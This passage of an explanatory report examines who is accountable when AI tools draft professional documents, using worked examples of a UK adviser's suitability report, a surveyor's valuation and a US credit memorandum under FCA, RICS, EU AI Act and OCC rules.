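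Source links would not have exposed the missing gift, just as they would not have exposed the car loan missing from Anna Webb's form. Brennan did have an advantage over most reviewers, because he was at the meeting and could have rung Marsh to check. Marsh also receives the report, so unlike Marcus Hale she has a chance to correct it. But clients don't always notice what a twenty-page letter leaves out, and she may assume that Brennan has remembered the flat.

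### The adviser

The FCA's individual conduct rules apply to Brennan personally and require him to act with due skill, care and diligence. The Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, is the FCA's general standard for how firms treat retail customers. Where it applies, he must also "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers", as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes.

Brennan is in breach only if the FCA shows that he was personally culpable, meaning he acted deliberately or his conduct fell below what was reasonable in the circumstances. A bad outcome alone is not enough. If he sent the report unread, he is in much the same position as the robo-signers. If he checked it against his own notes and missed one sentence from an hour's conversation, the case against him is weak, and weaker still if the firm expected him to send five reports a week on top of his meetings.

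Most of the consequences for Brennan would come from his employer. Advisers are not senior managers, but under the regime's certification rules the firm must certify each year that they are fit and proper. If it disciplines him for breaking a conduct rule, it must tell the FCA, and the breach will appear in the reference it gives his next employer. The FCA can also fine or ban an individual adviser, but it would be unlikely to do so over one letter.

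### The firm

Marsh's contract is with the firm, so she would normally claim against the firm, not Brennan. Suppose that by 2028 the portfolio has lost a quarter of its value, so the £60,000 she wanted for the flat is worth £45,000. If Brennan had recommended a savings account paying 4% for that part, she would have about £64,900, so her loss is about £19,900. She would probably get nothing for the fall in the other £120,000, because she could afford to leave that invested for ten years.

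The client would complain to the firm first. If it rejected her complaint, she could go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for her, decides what is fair and reasonable, and can make binding awards up to a limit that rises most years. She could also sue, because private individuals can claim for losses when a firm breaks the rules on suitability. She couldn't sue for a breach of the Consumer Duty, which only the FCA can enforce, though the ombudsman takes the duty into account.

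Marsh only needs to show that the advice ignored something she had told the firm, not that anyone was careless with the AI tool. The firm can't argue that it couldn't have known why the tool dropped the sentence. The FCA's view is that a lack of explainability does not excuse non-compliance, according to *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm can try to recover the £19,900 from the supplier if their contract allows it.

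### The senior manager and the duty of responsibility

Senior managers must follow additional conduct rules. They must take reasonable steps to ensure that the business they are responsible for is controlled effectively and complies with regulatory requirements. When they delegate, they must choose an appropriate person and oversee the work.

They also have a statutory *duty of responsibility*. The FCA can take action against a senior manager if it establishes four things:

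1. The person was a senior manager at the time.
2. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
3. The person was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach happened.
4. The person did not take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

The regulator has to prove all four. An Act of 2013 would have made a senior manager at a bank guilty of misconduct unless they could satisfy the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps, but Parliament removed that provision in 2016. In practice a manager still needs evidence, because an investigator who finds no minutes, test results or emails about the AI tool will probably conclude that nobody gave it much thought. The FCA's guidance tells its staff to judge managers by what they knew or should have known at the time.

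The third element is hard to apply to AI. In Marsh's case, one director runs the advice business, another bought the transcription tool and a third is in charge of compliance. Addleshaw Goddard says identifying the responsible senior managers is one of the first key questions, because many people may be involved. The regulators have considered making one person responsible for AI. According to Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI*, the FCA consulted on three options: a prescribed responsibility for AI, an addition to existing managers' statements, or guidance on reasonable steps.

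Mondaq reports that the FCA now describes it as good practice for individual senior managers to be accountable for AI within their own business areas, and responsible for its risks from the design stage. That would make the head of advice responsible for the error in Marsh's report. This makes sense, because she knows what a suitability report is for. A single head of AI might know far more about language models but not realise that a missing £60,000 matters. But the director who bought the tool negotiated its contract, which the head of advice may never have read.

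### The 2026 changes to the regime

The regulators' April 2026 changes to the SM&CR do little to change who answers for Marsh's report. They came out of a review intended to make the regime cheaper to run, and the July 2025 proposals dealt mostly with administration. For example, a firm that unexpectedly loses a senior manager would have twelve weeks to apply for approval of a replacement, whereas previously it had to obtain approval within that time. The duty of responsibility is set out in an Act of Parliament, so the regulators cannot rewrite its four elements or move the burden of proof through their rules.

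The government's Financial Services and Markets Bill is the natural place for Parliament to make changes that need legislation. In 2025 the Treasury proposed taking the certification regime out of statute so that the regulators could replace it with a lighter one. Brennan's firm might then have less paperwork each year about whether he is fit for his job. The conduct rules would presumably still apply to him, and the firm would still owe Marsh the money. The Treasury also proposed a ten-year limit on taking complaints to the ombudsman. This matters more to clients, because bad long-term advice can take more than ten years to come to light.

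Another proposal would change who answers for advice at some firms. Many advisers work for *appointed representatives*, businesses that have no authorisation of their own and trade under the authorisation of a larger firm, often called a network. The network is responsible for their advice, but individuals at appointed representatives are still covered by an older set of rules. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reports that the Treasury has consulted on bringing appointed representatives into the SM&CR. If Brennan worked for one, both his own boss and the managers at the network might then owe the duties of a senior manager. This would be fair if his boss chose the AI tool, but if the network imposed it, the boss could be blamed without having had any say in the choice.

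### Whether the existing regime is enough

The Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, thought that firms needed more help. Its report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published in January, quotes a regulator's remark that individuals are "on the hook". That is partly true. Brennan and his managers are accountable only if they fell below a reasonable standard, but the firm has to compensate Marsh even if everyone behaved reasonably and the tool still dropped the sentence.

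The committee was concerned that nobody had explained what a reasonable standard looks like for AI. It accused the regulators of a "wait and see" approach and urged the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026, covering how much senior managers need to understand the systems they oversee, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026). It wanted practical guidance that included the assurance expected of senior managers, according to Vixio's *Lawmakers Warn UK’s AI Oversight in Financial Services is Too Passive*.

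The FCA had already declined to write rules specific to AI. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said in December 2025 that the technology changes "every three to six months", according to the law firm BCLP (2025). That pace of change is a good argument against detailed rules, since a rule requiring a particular test could be out of date before it took effect, but a weaker argument against guidance, which the FCA can revise at any time.

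The industry also wanted clarity but disagreed about its form. TheCityUK, which represents financial and professional services firms, asked how the SM&CR applies when supply chains are complex and include unregulated technology companies. Some of its members wanted illustrative scenarios, while others thought any clarification should address clearly defined problems supported by evidence. The second group's caution is understandable, because supervisors can easily start treating an illustrative scenario as a minimum requirement.

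The FCA then published *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) on 6 July, which its board had commissioned from Sheldon Mills, one of the regulator's executive directors. The review considers how firms and consumers may delegate more financial decisions to AI by 2030. It left the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, though the law firm expected clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI. CMS's *The Mills Review* reports that Mills found the framework broadly sound but likely to come under strain as AI systems move from assisting people to acting for them.

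Mills made seven recommendations. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, another law firm, they include monitoring the move to autonomous models and adapting the regulatory frameworks to it, expanding the FCA's AI Lab, laying the foundations for finance carried out by AI agents, and using agents in supervision. None of these four would give the head of advice at Marsh's firm immediate practical guidance.

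The FCA published its promised examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026, a little over two months before the committee's deadline. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) reports that the publication contains 20 short case studies. The FCA's publication covers tools that come from a third party or that staff use to support decisions, so it covers the tool that drafted Marsh's report. The FCA plans to update the examples.

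The publication answers the committee's question about understanding only in general terms. Mondaq reports that senior managers must understand a model well enough to oversee and challenge its use in their area, but don't have to be experts in its technical detail. The head of advice probably needs to know that the tool can drop a qualification made later in a conversation, roughly how often that happens, and whether her advisers usually notice. She presumably doesn't need to know how it turns speech into text.

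David Rundle, a partner at BCLP, argues in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the FCA's findings do little to clarify what it expects. He has a point, because managers can recognise the extremes in the FCA's examples of good and bad AI governance, but most firms are somewhere in between. Enforcement cases might have shown which managers the regulators thought unreasonable, but there have been very few against senior managers under the regime, and none appears to concern AI.

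The FCA seems clear that approving each output is not enough. According to Lewis Silkin, it warns that firms can rely too heavily on manual review, which gives them false comfort while problems with the model remain. If people repeatedly have to step in to prevent bad outcomes, Mondaq notes, the firm should consider whether it needs to change the model or how it uses it. The head of advice could not defend herself simply by saying that Brennan had read the draft.

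### When the supplier changes the model without notice

Suppose the firm tested the tool thoroughly on past meetings in January 2026 and found that about 2% of the drafts left out something important, a rate its advisers could manage. In August the supplier replaced the tool's language model with a newer one that writes shorter, smoother reports, and told nobody. The change raised the omission rate to 10% before Marsh's meeting in September.

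The nearest precedent concerns a bank's IT migration. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new platform run by a supplier in the same corporate group, and many of them could not use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks for safety and soundness, fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB adequately managed the outsourcing, including steps to ensure that the bank obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready.

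Abarca's case shows that a senior manager can't rely on a supplier's word for something important. But TSB chose the date of its migration and had many months to ask questions. Marsh's firm didn't know there was anything to ask about, and a small firm has much less power over its suppliers than a bank. The statutory test allows for these differences, because it refers to what a person *in that position* could reasonably be expected to do.

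The FCA's examples of good and poor practice cover part of the problem. The FCA recommends that firms consider strengthening their contracts with key model suppliers so that they get notice of updates that might affect how they use the product, Mondaq reports. It also criticises firms that accepted vendors' assurances without testing them, according to the National Law Review, and firms that did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

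A right to notice of model updates is useful but limited. The transcription tool's seller may use an AI laboratory's language model, and can only pass on what the laboratory tells it. Some laboratories let customers stay on a fixed version of a model, which prevents silent changes until the laboratory retires that version. Even if notice arrives, it might describe the update as an improvement, which could be true for most tasks but not all.

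The firm can protect itself better by testing the tool regularly. It could keep recordings of 50 meetings, list the facts that the report on each one must include, and run the tool on all of them every week. If the tool leaves a required fact out of 2% of drafts, the firm would expect one faulty draft in each test. If it investigates whenever it finds four or more, it would have a false alarm about once a year. If the omission rate were 10%, it would find four or more in about 75% of tests. Most of the work is preparing the lists, which might take an experienced adviser a week or two. The firm would also need its clients' permission to use the recordings, or it could use invented meetings instead.

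Twelve advisers each sending five reports a week produce 60, so the new model would add about five faulty reports a week. If the firm has logged which reports the tool drafted after the change, it can recheck them and write to the clients concerned. Marsh would then get a corrected report in September 2026, when moving £60,000 into savings would probably cost her little.

No court or tribunal appears to have ruled on a case like this. A plain reading of the test might give the following results.

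| What the firm had done | Position of the head of advice |
|---|---|
| Tested once in January and never asked about updates | Weak, because the FCA has described both failings publicly |
| Obtained a right to notice, which the supplier ignored, but never retested | Arguable, and worse if advisers had complained about the new drafts |
| Tested weekly, found the fault and rechecked the reports | Strong, even though some clients received bad reports |
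| Wanted notice or testing, but the supplier refused both | Depends on whether she could have bought a different tool |

In all four cases the firm would still have to compensate any client who lost money, which is a reason not to set the standard for individuals too high. If managers were personally liable for every undetected update, the sensible ones would refuse to use these tools or would spend their time collecting evidence of diligence instead of reading reports. The case in the last row is the hardest. A director of a twelve-adviser firm can decline to buy a tool she has no way to check, even though she can't dictate terms to a software company.

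No single firm can see how far a fault like this has spread. If 300 firms of the same size used the tool, the August update would have added about 1,440 faulty reports a week, and each firm might receive only one or two complaints years later. Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026) report in *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* that this kind of shared dependency led Mills to conclude that regulators can no longer supervise firm by firm.

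The Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party, which lets the financial regulators oversee it directly. Vixio reports that the Treasury Committee wanted the major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of 2026. The legal test is whether a supplier's failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. A company that sells advisers a tool for meeting notes would clearly not meet this test, though the AI developer whose model it uses might.

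Incident reports could work sooner. According to The Paypers, the FCA has said that firms must include significant AI failures and near-misses in their incident reporting. If Marsh's firm reported the fault in the first week of September, the FCA could warn the other 299 firms.

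## Property valuations for lenders and the duty to disclose AI use

The FCA's rules on suitability reports don't cover disclosure of AI use, so Helen Marsh's adviser could have sent her the faulty report without mentioning that an AI tool had drafted it. Since 9 March 2026, however, the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), the professional body for people who value and manage property, has required its members to tell clients in writing before they use AI for anything important to the work. Mortgage lenders often rely on these surveyors' valuations to decide how much to lend.

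Pullinger and Rowlands (2025) wrote *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice*, a standard for RICS members, with a working group that included surveyors and a barrister. Members must follow every requirement that uses the word "must". RICS takes the standard into account in disciplinary cases and expects courts to do the same. The standard applies worldwide but binds only RICS members and the firms RICS regulates, so an outside software company that sells automated valuations directly to a lender does not have to follow it.

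### Which uses count

The standard covers AI outputs that have a "material impact" on the delivery of the service. Examples are a summary of documents that the surveyor relies on in a report, text that makes up a significant part of an opinion, and advice on which part of a building to inspect for a fault. Correcting the spelling in a finished report would presumably not count.

Each firm decides whether its use of AI has a material impact, and must record its reasons if it decides there is one. According to RICS's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025), respondents to the consultation objected to documenting uses without a material impact, and the working group agreed. That saves small firms some paperwork, but a firm that wrongly decides its use has no material impact leaves no record of its reasons for a client or RICS to challenge.

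Before using a system covered by the rules, the firm must assess in writing whether AI is the most appropriate tool for the job. It must also keep a register of its systems, listing each one's purpose, date of first use and next review date. It must ask outside suppliers for information, including how much liability they accept. If a supplier won't answer, the firm can still use the system as long as it records the missing information as a risk.

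### A valuation with one wrong floor area

Suppose Grace Adeyemi agrees to buy a terraced house for £225,000. Her lender asks a surveying firm for a valuation, and the firm's surveyor, Owen Hughes, visits the house and measures it at 75 square metres. An AI tool then finds three recent sales nearby and drafts the paragraph on value. In a simplified version of the usual method, it divides each sale price by that house's floor area, averages the results and multiplies the average by 75.

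| House sold | Price | Floor area used | Price per square metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Mill Row | £222,400 | 80 m² | £2,780 |
| 19 Mill Row | £196,000 | 70 m² | £2,800 |
| 7 Canal Street | £260,000 | 76 m² | £3,421 |

The average is £3,000 per square metre, which values Adeyemi's house at £225,000. But the tool missed a loft conversion at the Canal Street house, which has a real floor area of 92 square metres. Correcting the area lowers the Canal Street price to £2,826 per square metre, the average to £2,802 and the value of Adeyemi's house to about £210,000.

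Hughes would probably have questioned the £3,421 rate if he had seen it beside the other two. The draft gives only the average, and the resulting valuation looks right because it matches the price Adeyemi has agreed to pay. It is about 7% too high, and English judges have generally allowed a margin of error of about 5% for an ordinary house. If Adeyemi defaults and the lender loses £40,000, the firm would normally have to pay only if it was careless, and then no more than the £15,000 by which it overvalued the house.

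### The decision on reliability

Under the standard, someone has to use professional judgement to decide whether the tool's output is reliable, and put the decision in writing. In this case, the written decision might read as follows:

| Required content | What Hughes might write |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | The floor areas in the estate agents' listings are right |
| Main concerns | Listings may leave out loft conversions |
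| Reason for each concern | Too small an area makes the price per square metre too high |
| Whether anything could lessen it | Compare the areas with the houses' energy certificates |
| Effect on reliability, and whether the output is fit for use | Fit for use once someone has compared them |

Filling in this table honestly would probably have led Hughes to find the error. But BankBuild, a vendor in construction finance, points out that the fourth item covers whether anything could be done, not whether anyone did it. Hughes could name the energy certificates without opening them and still have a complete record. The wording also doesn't rule out using an AI tool to draft the decision.

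The decision must name the qualified surveyor who prepared it or supervised its preparation, and that surveyor must accept responsibility for the use of the output. RICS says that qualified surveyors already sign off reports written by others, and that the new procedure gives them more responsibility to be informed. Robo-signers also put their names on affidavits, but the new procedure improves on that by requiring Hughes to give reasons specific to this output. Such reasons are harder to fake in bulk than a signature, though a firm with a good template could still do it.

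If Hughes decides that the output isn't fit for its purpose, he must tell the client so in writing, with his reasons. Oddly, this means a surveyor may have to write to the lender about a bad draft it never saw, but only if the surveyor catches the error.

Firms that produce a high volume of outputs can generally check random samples at regular intervals instead of assessing each output, but they remain accountable for all of them. RICS doesn't set the sample size or the interval. Suppose a firm produces 2,000 automated valuations a month, 2% of them with a wrong floor area, and checks 50. It has about a 64% chance of finding at least one faulty valuation. The chance that it checks Adeyemi's is 2.5%, and no surveyor is required to accept responsibility for hers in particular.

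### Who the client is

The firm must tell the client in writing, before using the AI system, when it will use AI and for what purpose. The terms of engagement must include:

- the parts of the work that will involve AI;
- the extent of the firm's insurance cover for using AI, if available;
- how to contest the use of AI and how to seek redress;
- how to opt out, "if at all".

The firm must also be able to explain, on request, how the system works, what checks it made before adopting it and what it decided about the reliability of the output. When RICS consulted, respondents asked whether general information about AI in the terms and conditions would be enough. The working group considered this inappropriate where AI has a material impact.

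The client for a mortgage valuation is usually the lender. A large lender might sign one agreement covering thousands of valuations, with a clause stating that the firm uses AI to select comparable sales. That clause arguably meets the standard, but the lender can't learn from it whether AI was used in Adeyemi's valuation. To find out, the lender would have to ask for Hughes's decision, and it probably wouldn't think to do so until Adeyemi had stopped paying her mortgage.

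Adeyemi is not the client, so Hughes's firm need not tell her that it used AI, although she may rely on the valuation as much as the lender does. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that a surveyor who valued a modest house for a lender also owed a duty of care to the buyer, and that a disclaimer did not protect him. Hughes's firm could therefore still be liable to Adeyemi.

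Firms may not upload private and confidential data to an AI system without written consent from the "affected stakeholders". These could include the seller, whose living room appears in Hughes's photographs, so the seller might hear about the AI before Adeyemi does. RICS's summary for clients, the *Client information note*, mentions only the client's consent for the client's own data.

### The European exemption for reviewed text

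Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires organisations to label AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. RICS, by contrast, requires both review and disclosure.

Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the reviewer must have relevant knowledge, examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts. Correcting the grammar or approving the text without engaging with its content is not enough, and neither is a review by another AI system. The exemption no longer applies if an AI system makes a substantive change after the sign-off. The public should be able to easily find the name or function of whoever holds editorial responsibility,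 along with contact details.

A valuation for one lender falls outside the labelling rule because nobody publishes it. The Commission similarly excludes a consultant's AI-edited advice to a client. Its examples of covered text include AI-altered reports with investor information on a listed company's website. DLA Piper (2026) also includes market commentary that a financial firm publishes without substantive human review. A surveying firm in Dublin might therefore need a label on its monthly article about house prices but not on the valuations it sends to banks.

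The labelling duty has applied since 2 August 2026, as originally scheduled. The European Union amended the Act that summer but gave extra time only for another Article 50 duty, which requires makers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that software can detect. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that systems already on the market by 2 August had until 2 December to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

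The exemption gives publishers a good reason to review their text, but readers of an unlabelled article can't tell whether the author wrote it without AI or used AI and had someone check the result. That matters to readers who would check a reviewed AI draft more carefully than a human one.

### A footnote and a corrected report

In November 2026 the OCC published a framework for examining how US banks use AI. It uses "Super Intelligence", the term an executive order had introduced for AI a month earlier. In a footnote, the OCC discloses that it used AI to help prepare the document and adds: "The content has been reviewed, edited, and approved by a human."

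The OCC deserves credit for making this disclosure at publication, and in the same footnote it commits to providing a model of best practices for banks. But the disclosure has too little detail to be a good model. It doesn't identify the system, the sections it drafted or the person who approved them, and a reader can't tell whether the system lightly edited the text or completely rewrote it. Hughes could not satisfy RICS with a sentence like this. Under the EU's rule, a thorough review would probably have made the disclosure unnecessary.

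Deloitte Australia disclosed its use of AI much later. The IRS's AI guidelines cite the firm's partial refund as an example. Its report for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), dated 4 July 2025, reviewed the system that enforces conditions on welfare payments. Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, spotted invented references in the report and alerted journalists (Fortune, 2025). An email that DEWR later released shows that the department learned of the allegations from a journalist's enquiry and asked Deloitte to respond the same day.

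The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the original had not mentioned, according to BusinessNow.mt's *Deloitte caught using hallucinating AI in report for Australian government*. Deloitte refunded part of its fee of about A$439,000. The department's notice about the update, on the page for DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), described a small number of corrections to references and footnotes and did not mention AI. DEWR reports that it made further corrections in February 2026.

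In October 2025 Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". An earlier disclosure might have prompted someone at the department to look up a few of the references before publishing the report, though it would not have fixed them. Rudge found the problem without any disclosure because he knew the field, but most recipients of a valuation or an advice report don't have that knowledge.

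### What disclosure does to trust

Deloitte's reluctance is easy to understand. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants that people trust someone less after learning that they used AI. Trust fell by 16% among students, 18% among investors and 20% among clients of designers, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. It fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, but fell less among people who liked technology.

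Schilke and Reimann attribute the effect to legitimacy, meaning that people see AI use as a departure from how the work is supposed to be done. A 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, supports this explanation and traces the concern to the assumption that a human does the work. If that's right, the penalty may shrink as AI drafting becomes normal, though the researchers don't know whether it will.

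Trust fell more when someone else exposed AI use than when the user disclosed it, so people have some incentive to disclose, but only if they expect to be found out. Suppose a surveyor loses 18% of a client's trust by disclosing and 30% (an invented figure) by being exposed. Staying silent then loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above 60%. Few clients could detect AI use in a well-edited valuation, so a voluntary system would penalise honest firms. A mandatory rule reduces that disadvantage by making competitors disclose too, provided that RICS catches some of those who don't.

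The amount of detail in a disclosure seems to affect trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) showed 40 people news articles with no disclosure of AI use, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Only the detailed disclosure lowered trust, but readers checked the sources more often after either kind. This is the best evidence here that disclosure can lead people to check more, though the sample is small and mortgage lenders may behave differently from news readers.

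Lower trust is not necessarily a bad result, because clients should trust AI drafts less if they contain more errors than a surveyor's own work. Schilke and Reimann measured how much people trusted the user of AI, but not whether that trust matched the quality of the work. Bo's experiment suggests that trust may not match quality, since disclaimers mostly made people more sceptical of good and bad advice alike.

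### When a disclosure is useful

Disclosure is most useful when the recipient can act on it. If the firm had told Adeyemi's lender that AI chose the comparable sales, the lender could have checked the floor areas against the energy certificates in a few minutes and caught the error. A notice saying only that the firm "may use AI" would have left the lender able to do little except distrust every valuation equally. Lenders would soon stop reading such a notice if every surveying firm included it in its terms.

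A disclosure can also suggest that nobody is responsible for errors. Some respondents to the consultation thought a clear disclaimer on AI-generated content should be enough. RICS called disclaimers "wholly inappropriate" because every client, even one who accepts the disclaimer, is entitled to a surveyor's judgement. RICS's *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors' professional judgement* says the surveyor takes responsibility for the result because the AI system can't. *Smith v Eric S Bush* suggests that a court might be just as unsympathetic to a firm that blamed its software in the small print.

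Hughes's report might usefully include the sentence "An AI tool selected the comparable sales, and I checked their floor areas against the energy certificates." The lender would then know what to recheck, and the sentence would be false if Hughes hadn't opened the certificates. The lender would also know which valuations involved AI, so it could compare them with later sale prices to see whether they were worse than the others. A clause in the terms of engagement can't provide this information, and the standard does not require a statement in each report.

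## Credit memoranda and how US examiners judge human approval

A valuation like Hughes's is one of several documents a lender reads before making a loan. When the borrower is a business, a US bank normally summarises the case in a credit memorandum, which describes the borrower, analyses its accounts and recommends whether to lend. The memorandum stays inside the bank, unlike a mortgage application or a tax return. Bank examiners are the people most likely to question it later. They inspect banks for regulators and work largely from what is in the file.

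### What the file has to prove

Suppose Tidewell Refrigeration asks a national bank for a $1.5 million loan to buy a warehouse. Denise Park, the loan officer, submits a credit memorandum recommending the loan. Samir Haddad, a credit officer with authority to approve loans of this size, signs off on it.

The most important number in the memorandum is the debt service coverage ratio, the cash a business generates in a year divided by the loan payments it owes. This bank wants at least 1.25. An AI tool reads Tidewell's accounts, finds $500,000 of cash and $360,000 of payments, including those on the new loan, and drafts this calculation:

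500,000 ÷ 360,000 = 1.39

But $120,000 of the cash came from selling an old workshop, as note 9 to the accounts explains. Tidewell can't sell it again, so the ratio should be:

380,000 ÷ 360,000 = 1.06

At that level, Tidewell could not cover its payments if its cash fell 6%. A source link would not help much, because it would open the line "other income, $120,000", and that figure is correct.

Before banks had AI tools to prepare credit memoranda, an analyst copied the accounts into a standard template and wrote the analysis herself. That was slow, but typing in $120,000 of "other income" gave her a reason to ask what it was. The finished memorandum was therefore some evidence that a person at the bank had read the accounts, although an analyst could reuse last year's text. An AI-prepared memorandum is no evidence that anyone at the bank has read them.

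Federal safety-and-soundness standards apply whatever software a bank uses. Under these standards, a bank should record a loan's purpose and source of repayment. Before committing to the loan, it should consider the borrower's finances and character, any guarantor and the collateral. The standards don't specify that a person must do this, presumably because only a person could when they were written in 1995. Banks comply by giving named employees authority to lend up to set amounts. Haddad's signature means something only if the file shows that he or Park understood where Tidewell's money came from.

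### The gap in the April 2026 guidance

In 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued guidance on model risk, which US banks used to control the risk of faulty calculations. Banks were to test models before relying on them, monitor them afterwards, and have informed people who had not built the models challenge the results. In April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the guidance. The OCC (2026) also withdrew its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering.

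The new guidance has a narrower definition of a model and a $30 billion asset threshold, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. It also explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI. So if the bank uses a statistical formula to estimate Tidewell's chance of default, the guidance covers the formula but not the language model that writes the paragraph explaining the estimate.

The agencies still recognised that a bank's existing risk management should inform its controls on such tools, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). They also planned to ask the public how banks use generative and agentic AI, which Orrick (2026) expected might shape later supervision. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called for an assessment of whether the existing guidance was "fit for the future", according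 to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* warns banks not to wait and advises them to know where an AI system's output goes and who is accountable for it. Another, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, proposes testing whether a bank could name the individual accountable for every AI agent in its critical processes without first making a phone call. For Tidewell's memorandum, many banks would probably name a committee rather than an individual.

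### The OCC's examiner framework

The OCC addressed the excluded systems on 4 November 2026 in a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), and an accompanying framework, which it prepared with AI assistance. The framework covers national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). State banking supervisors had published their own framework in September.

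The OCC groups sixteen components under six pillars. The last column of this table applies them to the bank's drafting tool.

| Pillar | What it covers | For Tidewell's memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Summarise accounts, but not propose a risk rating |
| Risk | The consequences of a bad output or action | A loan that Tidewell can't repay |
| Control | Safeguards, including human approval and data governance | Park checks the draft before Haddad sees it |
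| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | A named executive answers for the tool |
| Resilience | Detecting, containing and repairing failures | The bank can find every memorandum that counted one-off income |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Regular tests on old loan files |

The main principle is that controls should depend on the harm a system could do, not on how advanced it is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. That seems right for those extremes, but a credit memorandum falls between them because it is an internal draft that can lead to a $1.5 million payment.

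### Drafting tools and underwriting tools

The framework has four illustrative risk tiers, which Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) reproduces with examples.

| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly, with some autonomy; hard to reverse | Real-time credit decisions; autonomous payments |
| 2, high | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision; human on the loop | AI-assisted underwriting; deciding what to do with money-laundering alerts |
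| 3, moderate | Supports a decision; mandatory human in the loop; reversible | Summarising documents for credit memoranda |
| 4, low | Takes no action; no customer or financial data | Answering employees' general questions |

Steptoe reports that examiners may weigh seven factors: the consequences of the decision, reversibility, customer or financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability and provenance. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), there is no mandatory scoring formula and no fixed set of controls for each tier.

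Tidewell's memorandum shows that the second and third tiers can be hard to separate. A summary of the accounts belongs in the third. If the tool also calculates the coverage ratio and writes that Tidewell "comfortably meets policy", it is arguably doing underwriting, which belongs in the second. Even a plain summary can determine the outcome if it omits note 9. The third tier is also meant for work with limited data sensitivity and a reversible result, but a business loan file often includes the owner's personal tax returns, and a bank can't easily recover $1.5 million that the borrower has spent on a warehouse.

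A tool can also move up a tier gradually. The OCC suggests that a use approved for internal research may need more review before it becomes relevant to decisions, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Using a tool outside its approved purpose may count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. For example, if the bank approved the tool only for summaries, Park's request for a risk rating may be a control failure even if the rating is right.

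Explainability matters most if the bank turns Tidewell down. The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes explainability in this framework as the ability to trace an output to a rationale that satisfies legal duties, such as telling applicants why a lender refused them. A business with revenue above $1 million generally has to ask for the reasons in writing, but the bank must then give the real ones. If Haddad refused because of the workshop sale but the tool had drafted a paragraph about weak restaurant demand, a letter based on that draft would give a false reason.

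### Human control, accountability and records

The OCC's component on human control covers both a human in the loop and a human on the loop. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the level of involvement may depend on the possible consequences, autonomy, reversibility and volume of work. Greenberg Traurig reports that a reviewer in either arrangement may need expertise, information, capacity, and the authority to reject, change or stop an action. These nearly match the four conditions that Anna Webb's case handler needed.

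The OCC adds that a high volume of approvals may undermine oversight. Crowell & Moring quotes the agency's warning against reducing a person's role to "a nominal click". The National Law Review reports that a nominal approval will not necessarily count as meaningful oversight. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) goes further, reporting that clicking "approve" doesn't count as real oversight.

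The bank can place its tool in the third tier partly because a person must approve every memorandum. If Haddad approves them without reading them, that reason no longer holds, and the tool is effectively underwriting the loans. Crowell & Moring therefore advises banks that they may need evidence of the human oversight their risk assessments rely on.

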